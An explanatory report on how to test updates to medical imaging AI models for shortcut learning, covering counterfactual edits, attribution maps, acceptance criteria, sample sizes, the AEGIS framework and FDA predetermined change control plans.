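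*RoentMod* has a similar problem. Its software edits chest X-rays to add a chosen disease, and two readers judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, although they saw no real images for comparison. But when asked for a disease other than an enlarged heart, the software often added an enlarged heart too, in 35% to 50% of images for most conditions and 92% for fluid in the lungs. If a model's estimate for an enlarged heart rises after the software adds a lung mass, the software may have enlarged the heart as well, so the higher estimate may be correct.

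Running both versions on the same edited images reduces this problem, since both receive the same artefacts, but fine-tuning could still make the new version more sensitive to them. The risk is greater if the developer also trained the model on edited images, since it could learn to ignore one generator's edits without ignoring the real shortcut. Xing and colleagues therefore used different generators for training and testing. With the strongest link, training on edited images reduced the share of changed answers from 59% to 12%.

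Researchers can also use generative models to search for features that no one has listed. DeGrave describes a 2023 audit of five skin-lesion models in which researchers trained generators to make each lesion look more benign or more malignant to a particular model. They discarded image pairs that did not reverse the model's answer, and two dermatologists rejected images with visible artefacts. The dermatologists then recorded how the remaining images differed, without knowing which model each pair came from.

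They most often noted darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also use. But the generators also altered the surrounding skin, and a pinker tint made some models more likely to predict cancer and others less likely. The researchers confirmed this by shifting the colours of 20,260 photographs with a simple formula, and the models responded in the directions the audit had suggested.

This kind of audit needs the model's weights. For two phone apps, the researchers extracted them from the installation files. A developer could train one set of generators on the old version and another on the new, then compare the lists of features that dermatologists identify for each. A feature missing from both lists could still be a shortcut if the generators are poor at changing it, as they probably were with lesion size.

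*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that a counterfactual may reflect the classifier, the generator's model of realistic images, or artefacts of the search. Its method uses no separate image generator and edits regions identified as important from the classifier's behaviour. A tester can restrict the search to one region, such as the corner where markers appear. The images may look less realistic, but the changes are easier to attribute to the classifier.

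### Shortcut testing

A patient's age affects much of a chest X-ray and can be a genuine clue to disease, so it is hard to erase or to control for by matching patients. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues developed a different test for such attributes in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained many versions of a model to encode age to different degrees, then checked whether the versions that encoded it more strongly were also less fair.

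Brown and colleagues first added a second output that predicts age. During training, the gradient from this output can push the shared layers to carry more information about age or, with its sign reversed, less. They trained five models at each of 25 settings, for a total of 125, and used a probe to measure how strongly each model encoded age. To measure fairness, they estimated how the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age. Finally, they excluded models with an AUC below 0.8 and calculated the correlation between encoding and unfairness. In the table, a positive correlation means that models encoding more of the attribute tended to be less fair.

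| Task and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Original: patients with fluid 3 years older on average | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Biased: 11 years older | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | Balanced: similar ages | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart, race | Original | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | Original: patients with acne 19 years younger | 0.18, not significant |

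The fluid experiment is a good check of the method because the correlation rose when the researchers strengthened the link with age and disappeared when they removed it. It also shows that a probe is not enough, since among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data but 47% after training on biased data. A developer looking only at AUC would have preferred the standard models trained on biased data, which scored slightly higher than those trained on the original data (0.901 against 0.882).

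The acne result is less clear. The model was much less sensitive for older patients, but Brown and colleagues found no clear sign that age encoding was the cause. There are other possible explanations. For example, acne may look different in older patients, or the data may include too few of them. A weak shortcut remains possible, though, because the correlation of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut in the fluid experiment.

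To test an update this way, the manufacturer would have to repeat the fine-tuning many times from the old weights, with the extra age output attached. The repeated runs would show whether the training data and procedure tend to produce a shortcut, but not how strongly the released version relies on it. The method also can't test an update that trains only the output layer, because the frozen layers would encode the same amount of age information in every run. Running it is realistic for a manufacturer but not for most hospitals.

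### Attribution maps and the dispute over explanations

An attribution map colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the model's answer. Many methods calculate this contribution from the gradient, which requires access to the model's weights. Others cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes, which requires only running the model.

Saliency maps can help a tester find a shortcut. In DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 study, the maps highlighted left/right markers and the edges of X-rays, and editing those regions confirmed that the model relied on them. Other groups that had trained models on similar data published only one to three maps each and did not notice a shortcut. A tester therefore needs to review maps for many images, which takes time and medical knowledge.

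*Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, a 2019 study of skin-lesion models, proposes that a map centred on an irrelevant region could warn a doctor to ignore the prediction, but cautions that one centred on the lesion does not show that the model's reasoning is sound. One of the study's models appeared to rely on the dark corners of the photographs.

Adebayo and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the warning. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to one class of training images, so they knew which models relied on which feature. When they knew where to look, attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When they examined only images without the added feature, as a tester unaware of it might, the maps did not reliably distinguish the affected models from normal ones. The maps also raised false alarms by highlighting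 features that a normal model did not use.

The researchers then asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a model that identified dog breeds. None of the explanation methods helped people who had not been told about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been told, only a method that tests named concepts helped, and only for visible shortcuts. Radiologists reading X-rays might do better than these participants. But the affected models relied very heavily on the added features, and a subtler shortcut in an updated model would probably be harder to find.

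Researchers also disagree about whether medical AI should have to be explainable at all. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients. They cautioned against requiring explanations and favoured thorough validation, including at outside hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use, because validation at outside hospitals can miss a shortcut that works in several hospitals.

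They disagree partly because they have different uses for the maps in mind. A doctor with one map cannot tell whether the diagnosis is right, but an auditor can collect hundreds of maps and test any pattern by editing images. The evidence supports using maps to find features to test, but not approving an update because its maps look clean. If the new version's maps highlight the corners more often than the old version's, the tester should run the marker experiment.

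### When age or sex is also a clinical clue

A printed marker has no bearing on disease, so any reliance on it is a fault. Reliance on age or sex is harder to judge. Breast cancer is far more common in women, so a model that uses sex may be more accurate overall but more likely to miss the disease in men.

Brown and colleagues propose treating reliance on such an attribute as a shortcut when it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. This allows for cases where age is useful, but the user still has to decide how much improvement is enough. They also suggest that any reliance on an attribute is likely to be a shortcut if the attribute has no known link to a disease or is a social category such as race.

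Removing demographic information can have drawbacks. When Yang and colleagues compared models that decide whether an X-ray is normal, those with smaller differences in error rates across age groups tended to have larger differences in calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates of disease (correlation −0.85). But the models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest at new hospitals. A manufacturer serving many hospitals may therefore have more reason to reduce reliance on age than a hospital adapting a model to its own patients.

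How doctors use the output also matters. DeGrave and colleagues note that a model may add little if it uses an X-ray to infer clinical facts the doctor already knows. If the model raises its estimate because the patient is old, and the doctor raises it again for the same reason, the final estimate counts age twice.

Clinical opinion about a feature can also change. Several of the skin-lesion models in DeGrave's audit responded to brown spots on the surrounding skin, which established guidelines for diagnosing melanoma do not include. These spots can indicate sun damage, a risk factor for melanoma, even though they might seem like a shortcut. A later study found such damage more often around melanomas than around harmless moles.

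Testers can evaluate an update without fully settling whether the model relies on a shortcut. They can compare how often the old and new versions miss patients who are unusual for their disease, such as men with breast cancer or older people with acne. These are conflict cases, in which the patient's age or sex makes the correct diagnosis seem less likely. If the new version is more accurate overall but misses more of these patients, clinicians need to decide whether the gain justifies the harm.

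### Shortcuts missing from the list

Most of these tests can miss shortcuts the tester hasn't thought of, because the tester has to name a feature before splitting, matching or editing images by it. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, notes that edit-based tests generally need an expert to identify the relevant features.

Testing at outside hospitals can reveal unlisted shortcuts, except those that work everywhere, as chest drains do. It usually doesn't identify the feature responsible.

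Masking parts of an image can help test whether a model relies on a shortcut. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) covered the clinically relevant parts of chest X-rays and retinal photographs and tested whether models could still classify the images. They also asked a radiology resident to interpret masked X-rays, which helps to show how much genuine information remains. If an updated model detects pneumonia better than the old version with the lungs covered, it has probably come to rely more on something outside them. However, models may behave unpredictably on masked images because these images look so different from the training data.

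Grouping images by their representations, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did with pneumothorax cases, can reveal specific candidate shortcuts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes SpRAy, a method that instead groups attribution maps to separate the strategies a model uses. A tester could apply SpRAy to both versions of the model and look for a group that appears only after the update, although the method has the same weaknesses as the maps it relies on.

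Reviewing the cases on which the two versions disagree is simpler and does not require diagnoses. When Model C replaces Model A, about 90 of the 1,000 answers change. About 45 change from healthy to diseased, all on images with the marker, and about 45 change from diseased to healthy, all on images without it. Half of the images in the whole test set have the marker. A radiologist comparing the two groups would have a good chance of noticing the difference, even if no one had suspected the marker.

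Real disagreements would be less tidy, because fine-tuning also changes some answers for no obvious reason. Reviewers would also struggle to detect a scanner signature that is invisible to the eye, though software could compare the two piles by scanner, date and other details in the image headers. A shortcut that both versions use equally will rarely cause them to disagree, so this review is better at finding shortcuts the update added than ones the old model already relied on.

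## Setting acceptance criteria and deciding whether to release an update

When a review of changed answers suggests that an update relies on the marker, someone still has to decide whether to release it. Developers can prepare by writing acceptance criteria, the results an update must reach, before they run any tests. If they choose the criteria afterwards, they may find reasons to excuse a poor result in a small group of patients.

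### Non-inferiority margins

The developer of an update usually needs to show that the new version is not meaningfully worse than the old one, rather than better on every measure. The non-inferiority margin is the largest loss in performance they would accept. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool from an Indian veterinary research institute, recommends justifying the margin from the known benefit of the existing treatment. For a diagnostic model, the developer can also work out how many more cases the new version could miss. A 5-percentage-point margin on sensitivity would allow up to 50 more missed cases per 1,000 diseased patients, which may be too many if the condition is a collapsed lung.

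Finding no significant difference between two versions is not enough to justify releasing an update. In the earlier marker example, 50 diseased images lacked the marker. If an update gets 45 of them right, its sensitivity in that group is 90%, the same as Model A's, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. A loss of 10 points is still possible. A non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin requires the whole interval to lie above 85%, so this update would fail for lack of evidence.

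Poor data can make a bad update more likely to pass. According to NIVEDI's calculator, poor follow-up biases non-inferiority trials toward finding non-inferiority. Wrong labels can have the same effect when two versions of a diagnostic model are compared, because they tend to shrink the measured difference between them.

### Separate criteria for conflict cases

A margin on overall sensitivity offers little protection against shortcuts. Suppose 10% of diseased patients lack the marker, and an update lowers sensitivity in that group from 90% to 45% without changing it in other patients. Overall sensitivity falls by only 4.5 points, within a 5-point margin. The developer therefore needs a separate criterion for each combination of diagnosis and marker.

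Requiring an update to pass all four criteria blocks more good updates, though it does not make a bad release more likely. If four independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing a good update, the chance that it passes all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. Larger samples reduce this problem by making each test more likely to pass a good update.

Developers can also set a criterion using edited images, which does not depend on rare patients. For example, they could require that the share of answers that change when the marker is added to healthy images be at most 3 percentage points higher in the new version than in the old one. The update tested earlier on 400 images would fail because this share rose by 10 points.

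A developer can also limit how many answers an update may change on the reference panel. Setting a separate limit for each group prevents the changes from being concentrated in one group, which a single limit for the whole panel would allow. For example, a 2% limit on a panel of 1,000 images allows 20 changed answers. If all 20 were new mistakes on the 50 diseased images without the marker, sensitivity in that group would fall from 90% to 50%.

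Limits also have to allow for ordinary variation between versions. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared successive risk models for breast cancer, cardiovascular disease and sepsis. The top 5% of patients by risk overlapped by at most 64.8% from one model to the next. A rule that allowed only a few changes in which patients were rated high-risk would have blocked all of those updates, whether or not they were improvements.

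### Finding 283 diseased patients without the marker

Suppose the old version's sensitivity among diseased patients without the marker was 90%, and the developer wants to show that the new version's has not fallen by 5 points. By convention, the test has a 2.5% chance of passing a version whose sensitivity is really 85%. The developer also wants an 80% chance of passing a version that is still at 90%. The number of cases needed is

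n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05²

or about 283. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 2.5% and the 80%. Halving the margin would quadruple the number, to about 1,130. Raising the chance of passing all four criteria to 80% would take about 458 cases in each group, if all four start at 90%.

Diseased patients without the marker are hard to find. If 5% of scans show the disease and 10% of diseased patients lack the marker, only one scan in 200 qualifies, so the developer would have to search about 56,600 scans to find 283. A hospital that performs 20,000 scans a year would need almost three years to produce that many. Healthy patients with the marker are much easier to find. If 10% of healthy patients have it, the developer would find 283 of them in about 3,000 scans.

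An enriched test set, which includes more of the rare cases, reduces the work. The developer can search the archive for confirmed diagnoses first, then check about 2,830 diseased patients' images for the marker. Sensitivity and specificity within each group remain meaningful, but the model's accuracy on the whole set no longer matches the accuracy expected in a hospital. Searching by diagnosis may also favour obvious cases if doctors missed the subtle ones.

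If ten hospitals pooled their cases, each would need to search only about 5,660 scans. Pooling works for a feature that means the same thing everywhere, such as a chest drain. But if only one hospital's marker acts as a shortcut, cases from the other nine could hide the loss in performance there. Removing the marker from diseased images would give a single hospital 283 test cases from about 5,660 scans, although the edits may leave artefacts.

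The calculation also treats the old version's 90% as exact, when it is usually an estimate. A paired design avoids this by running both versions on the same patients. The number of cases needed then depends on the share of cases in which exactly one version is right. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the limits for that share as 0 and 18% when both versions have a sensitivity of 90%. The share is 18% when the two versions' mistakes are unrelated, and it would be much nearer zero for an update that changes few answers.

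| Test, for diseased patients without the marker | Cases needed | Scans to search |
|---|---|---|
| New version against a fixed value of 90% | 283 | 56,600 |
| Paired, one version right in 5% of cases | 157 | 31,400 |
| Paired, one version right in 10% of cases | 314 | 62,800 |
| Separate patients for each version | 1,132 in total | 226,400 |
| Detecting a fall from 90% to 45% | 20 | 4,000 |

The paired figures in the table come from a simple approximation. *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* planned a paired trial with the same margin, error rate and power using a different formula, which gave 350 patients for 10% disagreement, compared with 314 in the table.

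The last row shows that detecting a strong shortcut takes far fewer cases than ruling out a small loss. If the developer requires at least 15 correct answers out of 20, a model with 90% sensitivity fails about 1% of the time, and a model like Model C, with 45%, passes less than 1% of the time. A hospital that cannot find 283 cases can therefore still test for a strong shortcut.

### Small losses over many updates

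A model can get worse over several updates even if each one passes its test. If developers compare each version only with the one before and accept a drop in sensitivity of up to 5 percentage points, sensitivity could fall from 90% to 86%, then 82%, then 78%. Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated how an AI device can get worse over a series of approved updates. An update could pass if it improved either sensitivity or specificity and was no more than 5 percentage points worse on the other. The simulated manufacturer alternated between the two measures, each time losing 2.5 points on one and gaining 1.25 on the other. When the rule compared each proposal only with the latest version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 and specificity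 from 0.787 to 0.719 over about nine updates. Comparing each proposal with the original version kept both near 0.78.

However, comparing proposals only with the original can lose later improvements. In a second simulation, proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The original's sensitivity was 0.697. The final version's sensitivity was 0.749 under the rule that compared proposals only with the original, and 0.801 under the rule that compared them only with the latest version. A stricter rule, which tested each proposal against every version approved so far, did well in both simulations, ending at 0.778 in the first and 0.799 in the second.

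The stricter rule is slower to approve good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, its average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.753, against 0.771 for the rule that compares each update only with the latest version. The stricter rule assumes a stable patient population, a limitation that *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) also emphasises. When the simulated population changed so that different versions were better at different times, the stricter rule's average sensitivity was 0.687, worse than keeping the original model (0.712).

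A developer worried about shortcuts should apply the same comparisons to conflict cases.

### Reusing the same test set

Conflict cases are so scarce that developers will want to reuse them for the next update. But if they try many versions and keep those that pass, they will eventually select some that suit the test cases by chance.

Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated using the same 100 test cases to evaluate 50 proposed updates. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The simulated developer altered the weight of an irrelevant variable and, whenever a change passed, went further in the same direction. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but the procedure approved at least one worse model in 75% of the runs. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had risen by at least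 0.02, but it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

That simulation is a deliberately bad case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that popular machine-learning benchmarks have remained useful despite years of reuse, partly because the models people test on them are similar. Successive versions of one device are likely to be similar too, but those benchmarks usually contain far more cases than a hospital's set of conflict cases.

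One defence is to tell the developer only whether the update passed. Another is to divide a single error allowance among all the tests. The simplest division is very strict because it allows for every version the developer might end up testing. Each pass or fail can influence the next proposal, so 15 updates give 32,767 possible versions. Feng, Pennello and colleagues made the tests less strict by passing an approved update's share of the allowance to later tests and by accounting for similarity between versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, the simple method approved two updates on average and ended with an AUC of 0.75, while their best method approved 5.5 and ended with an AUC of 0.80.

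Adding random noise to the reported results also makes them harder to exploit. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) introduced a reusable test set that works this way, but noise-based methods generally need more cases than medical developers have.

Fresh test cases avoid the problem and create another, because the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues (2026), in *Learning, Potential, and Retention*, a paper by FDA scientists, separate the two effects by running the old version on the new set:

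- Learning is the new version's score on the new set minus the old version's score on the new set.
- Potential is the old version's score on the old set minus its score on the new set.
- Retention is the new version's average score on earlier sets, with more weight on recent ones.

The change a developer would normally report equals learning minus potential. For example, if the old version scores 90% on the old set and the new version scores 90% on the new set, the reported change is zero. If the old version scores 95% on the new set, learning is −5 points, but the reported change doesn't show this loss because the new set is easier.

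Burgon and colleagues tried the measures on chest X-ray models that were updated four times, with 300 test patients at each step. In one run, the patient population changed twice, and performance peaked at the second update, where potential was lowest. The high score therefore came more from easier patients than from a better model. However, retention would not reveal a new shortcut if the marker it relied on had the same link to disease in the earlier sets.

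### How AEGIS turns results into decisions

In *AEGIS*, Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) describe software that applies written criteria to each new version of a model. The first module keeps a growing training set, a fixed "Golden" set used only for evaluation, and a batch of new cases used first to test the model and then added to the training set. The second module calculates performance, fairness and drift scores. The third checks these scores against thresholds in a fixed order and returns the first decision that applies. The thresholds below are from the sepsis trial.

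| Decision on the new version | Condition |
|---|---|
| Reject | Sensitivity below 0.65 |
| Clinical review | Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first approved version's |
| Conditional approval | Drift score from 0.30 to 0.70, or a poor fairness or explainability score |
| Approve | None of the above |

A separate alarm for the version already in use goes off if that version does badly on the new batch or if the drift score exceeds 0.90. A new version can therefore be ready for release when the current one has set off the alarm.

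The sepsis trial used records of 20,336 intensive-care patients from one hospital, 4,067 of whom were in the Golden set. The drift score was the share of 34 monitored features, such as vital signs, whose distributions had changed significantly. The researchers designed the later batches to trigger particular decisions.

| Version | New batch | Sensitivity | Drift score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
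| 0 to 5 | Same hospital | 0.723 to 0.753 | 0.000 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.412 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | Same hospital | 0.702 | 0.000 | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme values | 0.697 | 1.000 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Same hospital | 0.824 | 0.029 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 corrupted records | 0.428 | 1.000 | Reject, with alarm |

The software gave the intended results, but some of them are questionable. Version 8 was not sent for clinical review, even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the reference, a larger shortfall than version 7's. The paper links this to a rule that sets the comparison aside when the alarm is active, but its main list of rules doesn't include it. Version 8 was also not given conditional approval, because its drift score was above the 0.30 to 0.70 band. Version 9 passed because the comparison with the reference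 covered only sensitivity. Its specificity had fallen from the original 0.933 to 0.856, which more than doubles the false-alarm rate.

The thresholds are also narrow for the amount of data. When the researchers resampled the Golden set, version 7 received the same decision only 59% of the time. They recommend confidence intervals for smaller samples.

A separate test used real differences between the two hospitals. With batches of 100 patients, every batch from the second hospital had a higher drift score than every batch from the first (AUC 1.00), but none reached the 0.30 threshold. With batches of 200, 11% of those from the second hospital reached it, and with batches of 500, all of them did, with no false alarms.

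The brain-tumour trial tested a model that outlines tumours on MRI scans, with a Golden set of 200 patients. AEGIS could only approve or reject each version. A new version needed a Dice score of at least 0.676 and had to beat the last approved version. AEGIS rejected the first two versions and approved the next five, whose scores rose from 0.690 to 0.742. The Golden set contained only scans taken after treatment, but from version 7 the training data also included scans taken before treatment. Versions 8 to 12 scored between 0.698 and 0.723, and AEGIS rejected them all. Meanwhile, performance on the new batches generally improved, reaching 0.931 for version 11.

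The alarm in this trial was less informative. It compared the new version's score on the latest batch with the previous version's score on the previous batch, so a harder batch could set it off. A fall from 0.748 to 0.745 triggered the alarm at version 3.

The brain-tumour results also show how losses can add up across updates. If the rule had tolerated a loss of 0.019 from the last approved version, AEGIS would have approved versions 8 to 12 in turn, and the score would have fallen from 0.742 to 0.698. If it had compared every version with version 7 instead, with the same tolerance, only version 8 would have passed.

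### Whether AEGIS would catch a new shortcut

Suppose AEGIS evaluated the update from Model A to Model B, which relies only on the marker. If the Golden set had the same mix of markers as the training data, sensitivity and specificity would stay at 90%. The patients would be the same, so the drift score would be zero, and AEGIS would approve the update. Afdideh and colleagues state that their drift score measures only changes in the inputs, not changes in how features relate to outcomes. The score also does not measure which features the model relies on.

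If staff began printing the marker on half of all images after release, Model B's sensitivity on the next batch would fall to 0.50, below the 0.65 floor, and set off the alarm. The drift score probably wouldn't reveal the cause, because one changed feature out of 34 gives a score of only 0.03.

AEGIS's explainability score measures how much a model's top features dominate its predictions, so it could stay the same if one dominant feature replaced another. At worst, a poor score leads to conditional approval, and the brain-tumour trial did not use the score. The researchers also measured the correlation between each sepsis model version's feature ranking and the original's. It stayed at about 0.90 or above until the corrupted version 10, when it fell to 0.59. This correlation is more useful for detecting changes in the features a model relies on, but it was not among the decision rules.

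A feature ranking can be stable across versions of a model and still include a bad feature, because comparing versions does not expose a fault they all share. Length of stay in intensive care was consistently among the sepsis model's top features, and the records covered each patient's whole stay. A doctor trying to predict sepsis early would not yet know how long the patient would stay, and sepsis itself can prolong the stay. The researchers acknowledge that the task looks back over completed stays and was not a clinical evaluation.

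AEGIS would allow a better check. Its general design rejects a version if any safety measure falls below its floor, so a manufacturer could make accuracy on conflict cases one of those measures. Model B would score 0% and Model C 45%, and AEGIS would reject both.

### Choosing how to release

A developer with test results has more choices than approval and rejection.

| Evidence | Reasonable choice |
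|---|---|
| The update meets every criterion, including those for conflict cases | Approve |
| The update meets the overall criteria, but there are too few conflict cases to be sure | Run it in shadow mode |
| The update meets the criteria at some hospitals and others remain untested | Release it at the tested sites |
| The update clearly loses more than the margin in any group | Reject |
| A released update fails, and the previous version still meets the criteria | Return to the previous version |

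In shadow mode, the new version analyses real patients' scans, but staff see only the old version's answers, so new cases can be collected without affecting care. At the hospital with 20,000 scans a year, about 100 a year would come from diseased patients without the marker. Ten weeks would yield about 20 of these scans, enough to detect a shortcut as strong as Model C's if the hospital confirms the diagnoses. Ruling out a 5-point loss would take almost three years.

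Releasing the update at a few sites first also tests how doctors respond to its answers, but it exposes patients to any mistakes. Ardic and Dinc (2026), in *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, recommend acceptance tests at each site and note that limited first releases suit models whose performance depends on local equipment. The sites should include some that use the marker differently from the hospital that supplied the training data.

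A manufacturer can return to the previous version only if it has kept that version's weights, image-processing software and decision threshold. It should also test that version on recent patients, because data drift may have made it less accurate since the update. In the last round of the sepsis trial, AEGIS rejected the new version and raised an alarm about the current one. In that situation, a hospital may have to stop using the model until the manufacturer shows that one of its versions is safe.

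## What change control plans require of an updated model

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask FDA to authorise its acceptance criteria in advance, as part of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to a device and how it will test each one. The manufacturer can release a change that follows an authorised plan without a new application, even if the change could significantly affect the device's safety. FDA therefore reviews the tests once, before anyone has trained the updates, and the manufacturer may never run a test that the plan leaves out.

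FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The two versions appear to differ little. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary of the August version, describes the same three parts and gives the same page numbers for the decision chart and the six worked examples as in the December text. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can propose another approach that satisfies the law. But once FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer has to follow it.

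### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists the planned changes. FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These can include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from more scanner models, or improving performance for a particular group of patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

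FDA's hypothetical examples show which changes would require a new submission. One concerns software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model for higher sensitivity and to add compatible X-ray machines. If the manufacturer used the same images to train the software to find collapsed lungs, it would need a new submission, because that function isn't in the plan.

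The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes, for each change, how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and deliver the update. The protocol contains the acceptance criteria, so it matters most for detecting a shortcut.

The third part, the Impact Assessment, compares the benefits of each change with its risks, including bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It also covers how the changes would affect one another and what their combined effect would be. The manufacturer writes the assessment before the updates exist, so it can cover only the problems the manufacturer anticipates. A manufacturer could list reliance on the marker in the earlier examples as a risk, and link that risk to a test, only if it already knew about the marker.

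### What the protocol covers

Retraining usually requires new data. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they will collect and label the data, and how they will keep the test cases away from the people developing the model. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites. If those sites use the marker differently, testing on their data could reveal that a model relies on it.

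The manufacturer states which parts of the model can change during retraining and what will trigger it, such as a certain amount of new data or signs of data drift. FDA asks about the model's architecture, whether only certain coefficients will change, and how the manufacturer will limit overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work well on new ones.

The performance evaluation sets out the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria. The manufacturer also has to check that the update has not harmed anything it was meant to leave unchanged. FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. Suppose the original has a sensitivity of 90%, the first update raises it to 95%, and the second lowers it to 89%. If the allowed drop is 5 percentage points, and ignoring sampling error, the second update passes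 against the original but fails against the first update. In simulations, Feng and colleagues showed that comparison with the original guards against a series of small losses, while comparison with the latest version protects improvements made since.

FDA lets the manufacturer specify in the plan what the new version must achieve in each comparison. In FDA's example of an intensive-care monitor, the retrained model must raise significantly fewer false alarms while its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The example gives no margin relative to the previous version.

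The update procedures cover delivery, user training, labelling and monitoring. FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has an authorised plan and, after an update, summarise the device's current performance and the data behind the change. FDA also asks whether users can read the new labelling before installing an update, and whether they can decline the update. If the data summary showed that the new training images came from a specialist chest centre and a screening clinic, a hospital would have reason to ask whether the model had learned to tell the two sites' images apart.

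Some devices could update themselves without human review. FDA will consider plans for such updates, and suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change. Any shortcut test for such a device would also have to run automatically.

### Global and local changes

The plan has to state whether a change will be the same on every device or will vary by hospital or patient. FDA calls these global and local adaptations. For a local adaptation, the manufacturer must also describe the conditions that justify it. In FDA's example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition and installs the new version only at the applicable sites.

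Local adaptation makes it harder to choose test data, because a manufacturer could reasonably argue that a version trained for one hospital needs to work only there. Results from other hospitals still matter, since a test on local images alone would not expose a model that, like Model C, gives the marker as much weight as the lung. Even if such a model is never used elsewhere, it could fail if staff at its own hospital started using the marker differently.

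A manufacturer that makes both kinds of change may adapt version 1 to a hospital and later release version 2 to everyone. The hospital then either loses its adaptation or needs a new one based on version 2. The new adaptation could learn a shortcut that the old one did not, so the old one's success in local testing is not evidence that the new one will pass.

### Failed changes and deviations

FDA wants the protocol to state that if a change fails its performance evaluation and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not release the change. The one exception is that the manufacturer can test again if an investigation finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

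A corrupted image file would be a good reason to repeat a test, but other explanations, such as wrong labels, deserve more suspicion. If a model relies on the marker, its mistakes will be concentrated in the conflict cases, and a reviewer who trusted the model might conclude that those cases were mislabeled. Removing them and testing again would remove the evidence of the shortcut. The manufacturer should therefore have someone check the disputed labels, along with those of an equal number of cases the model got right, without seeing the model's answers.

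A deviation occurs when the manufacturer does not or cannot follow the plan. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer had planned the change but had to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in its protocol, so it needed a new submission. Releasing an update that missed its acceptance criteria would also be a deviation. A device whose changes deviate from the plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

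Holding back a planned change is not a deviation from the plan, so a manufacturer can run a shortcut test that the plan does not mention and decide not to release the update.

The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose a plan allows retraining that raises the AUC without lowering sensitivity or specificity. Model C meets those criteria on data like its training data, where its AUC is higher than Model A's, so the plan would allow its release.

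FDA might not look closely at that update later, either. When the manufacturer next applies to change the device, it should summarise its updates under the plan, but FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. The manufacturer must keep the test records in its quality system, but records of AUC, sensitivity and specificity would not reveal the marker.

### Questions that come close to feature reliance

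An appendix to the guidance suggests questions for manufacturers to consider when they write a protocol. Several could help a careful manufacturer discover that a model relies on a shortcut.

| Subject of FDA's question | How it could expose the marker | How it could miss the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of sites, scanners and imaging protocols in the data | Shows that some images come from a ward with its own scanner | Does not require a count of diseased and healthy patients for each scanner |
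| Bias introduced by retraining | Manufacturer names the marker as a risk | Manufacturer considers only age, sex and race |
| High-risk subgroups, such as imaging protocols | Sensitivity without the marker falls from 90% to 45% | Manufacturer reports only AUC, which is 0.90 in each marker group for both models |
| Challenging cases | Manufacturer includes conflict cases | Manufacturer includes only subtle disease |
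| Earlier patients' data rerun on the new version | Answers change according to the marker | Nobody sorts the changed answers by marker |
| Criteria for returning to an earlier version | Manufacturer includes a fall in accuracy on conflict cases | Overall accuracy has not fallen |

The first row shows that a sensible question can easily miss the problem. Half of the images in the original example have the marker, so a summary of the dataset would look reassuring. The link between the marker and the disease appears only when the manufacturer counts diseased and healthy patients separately.

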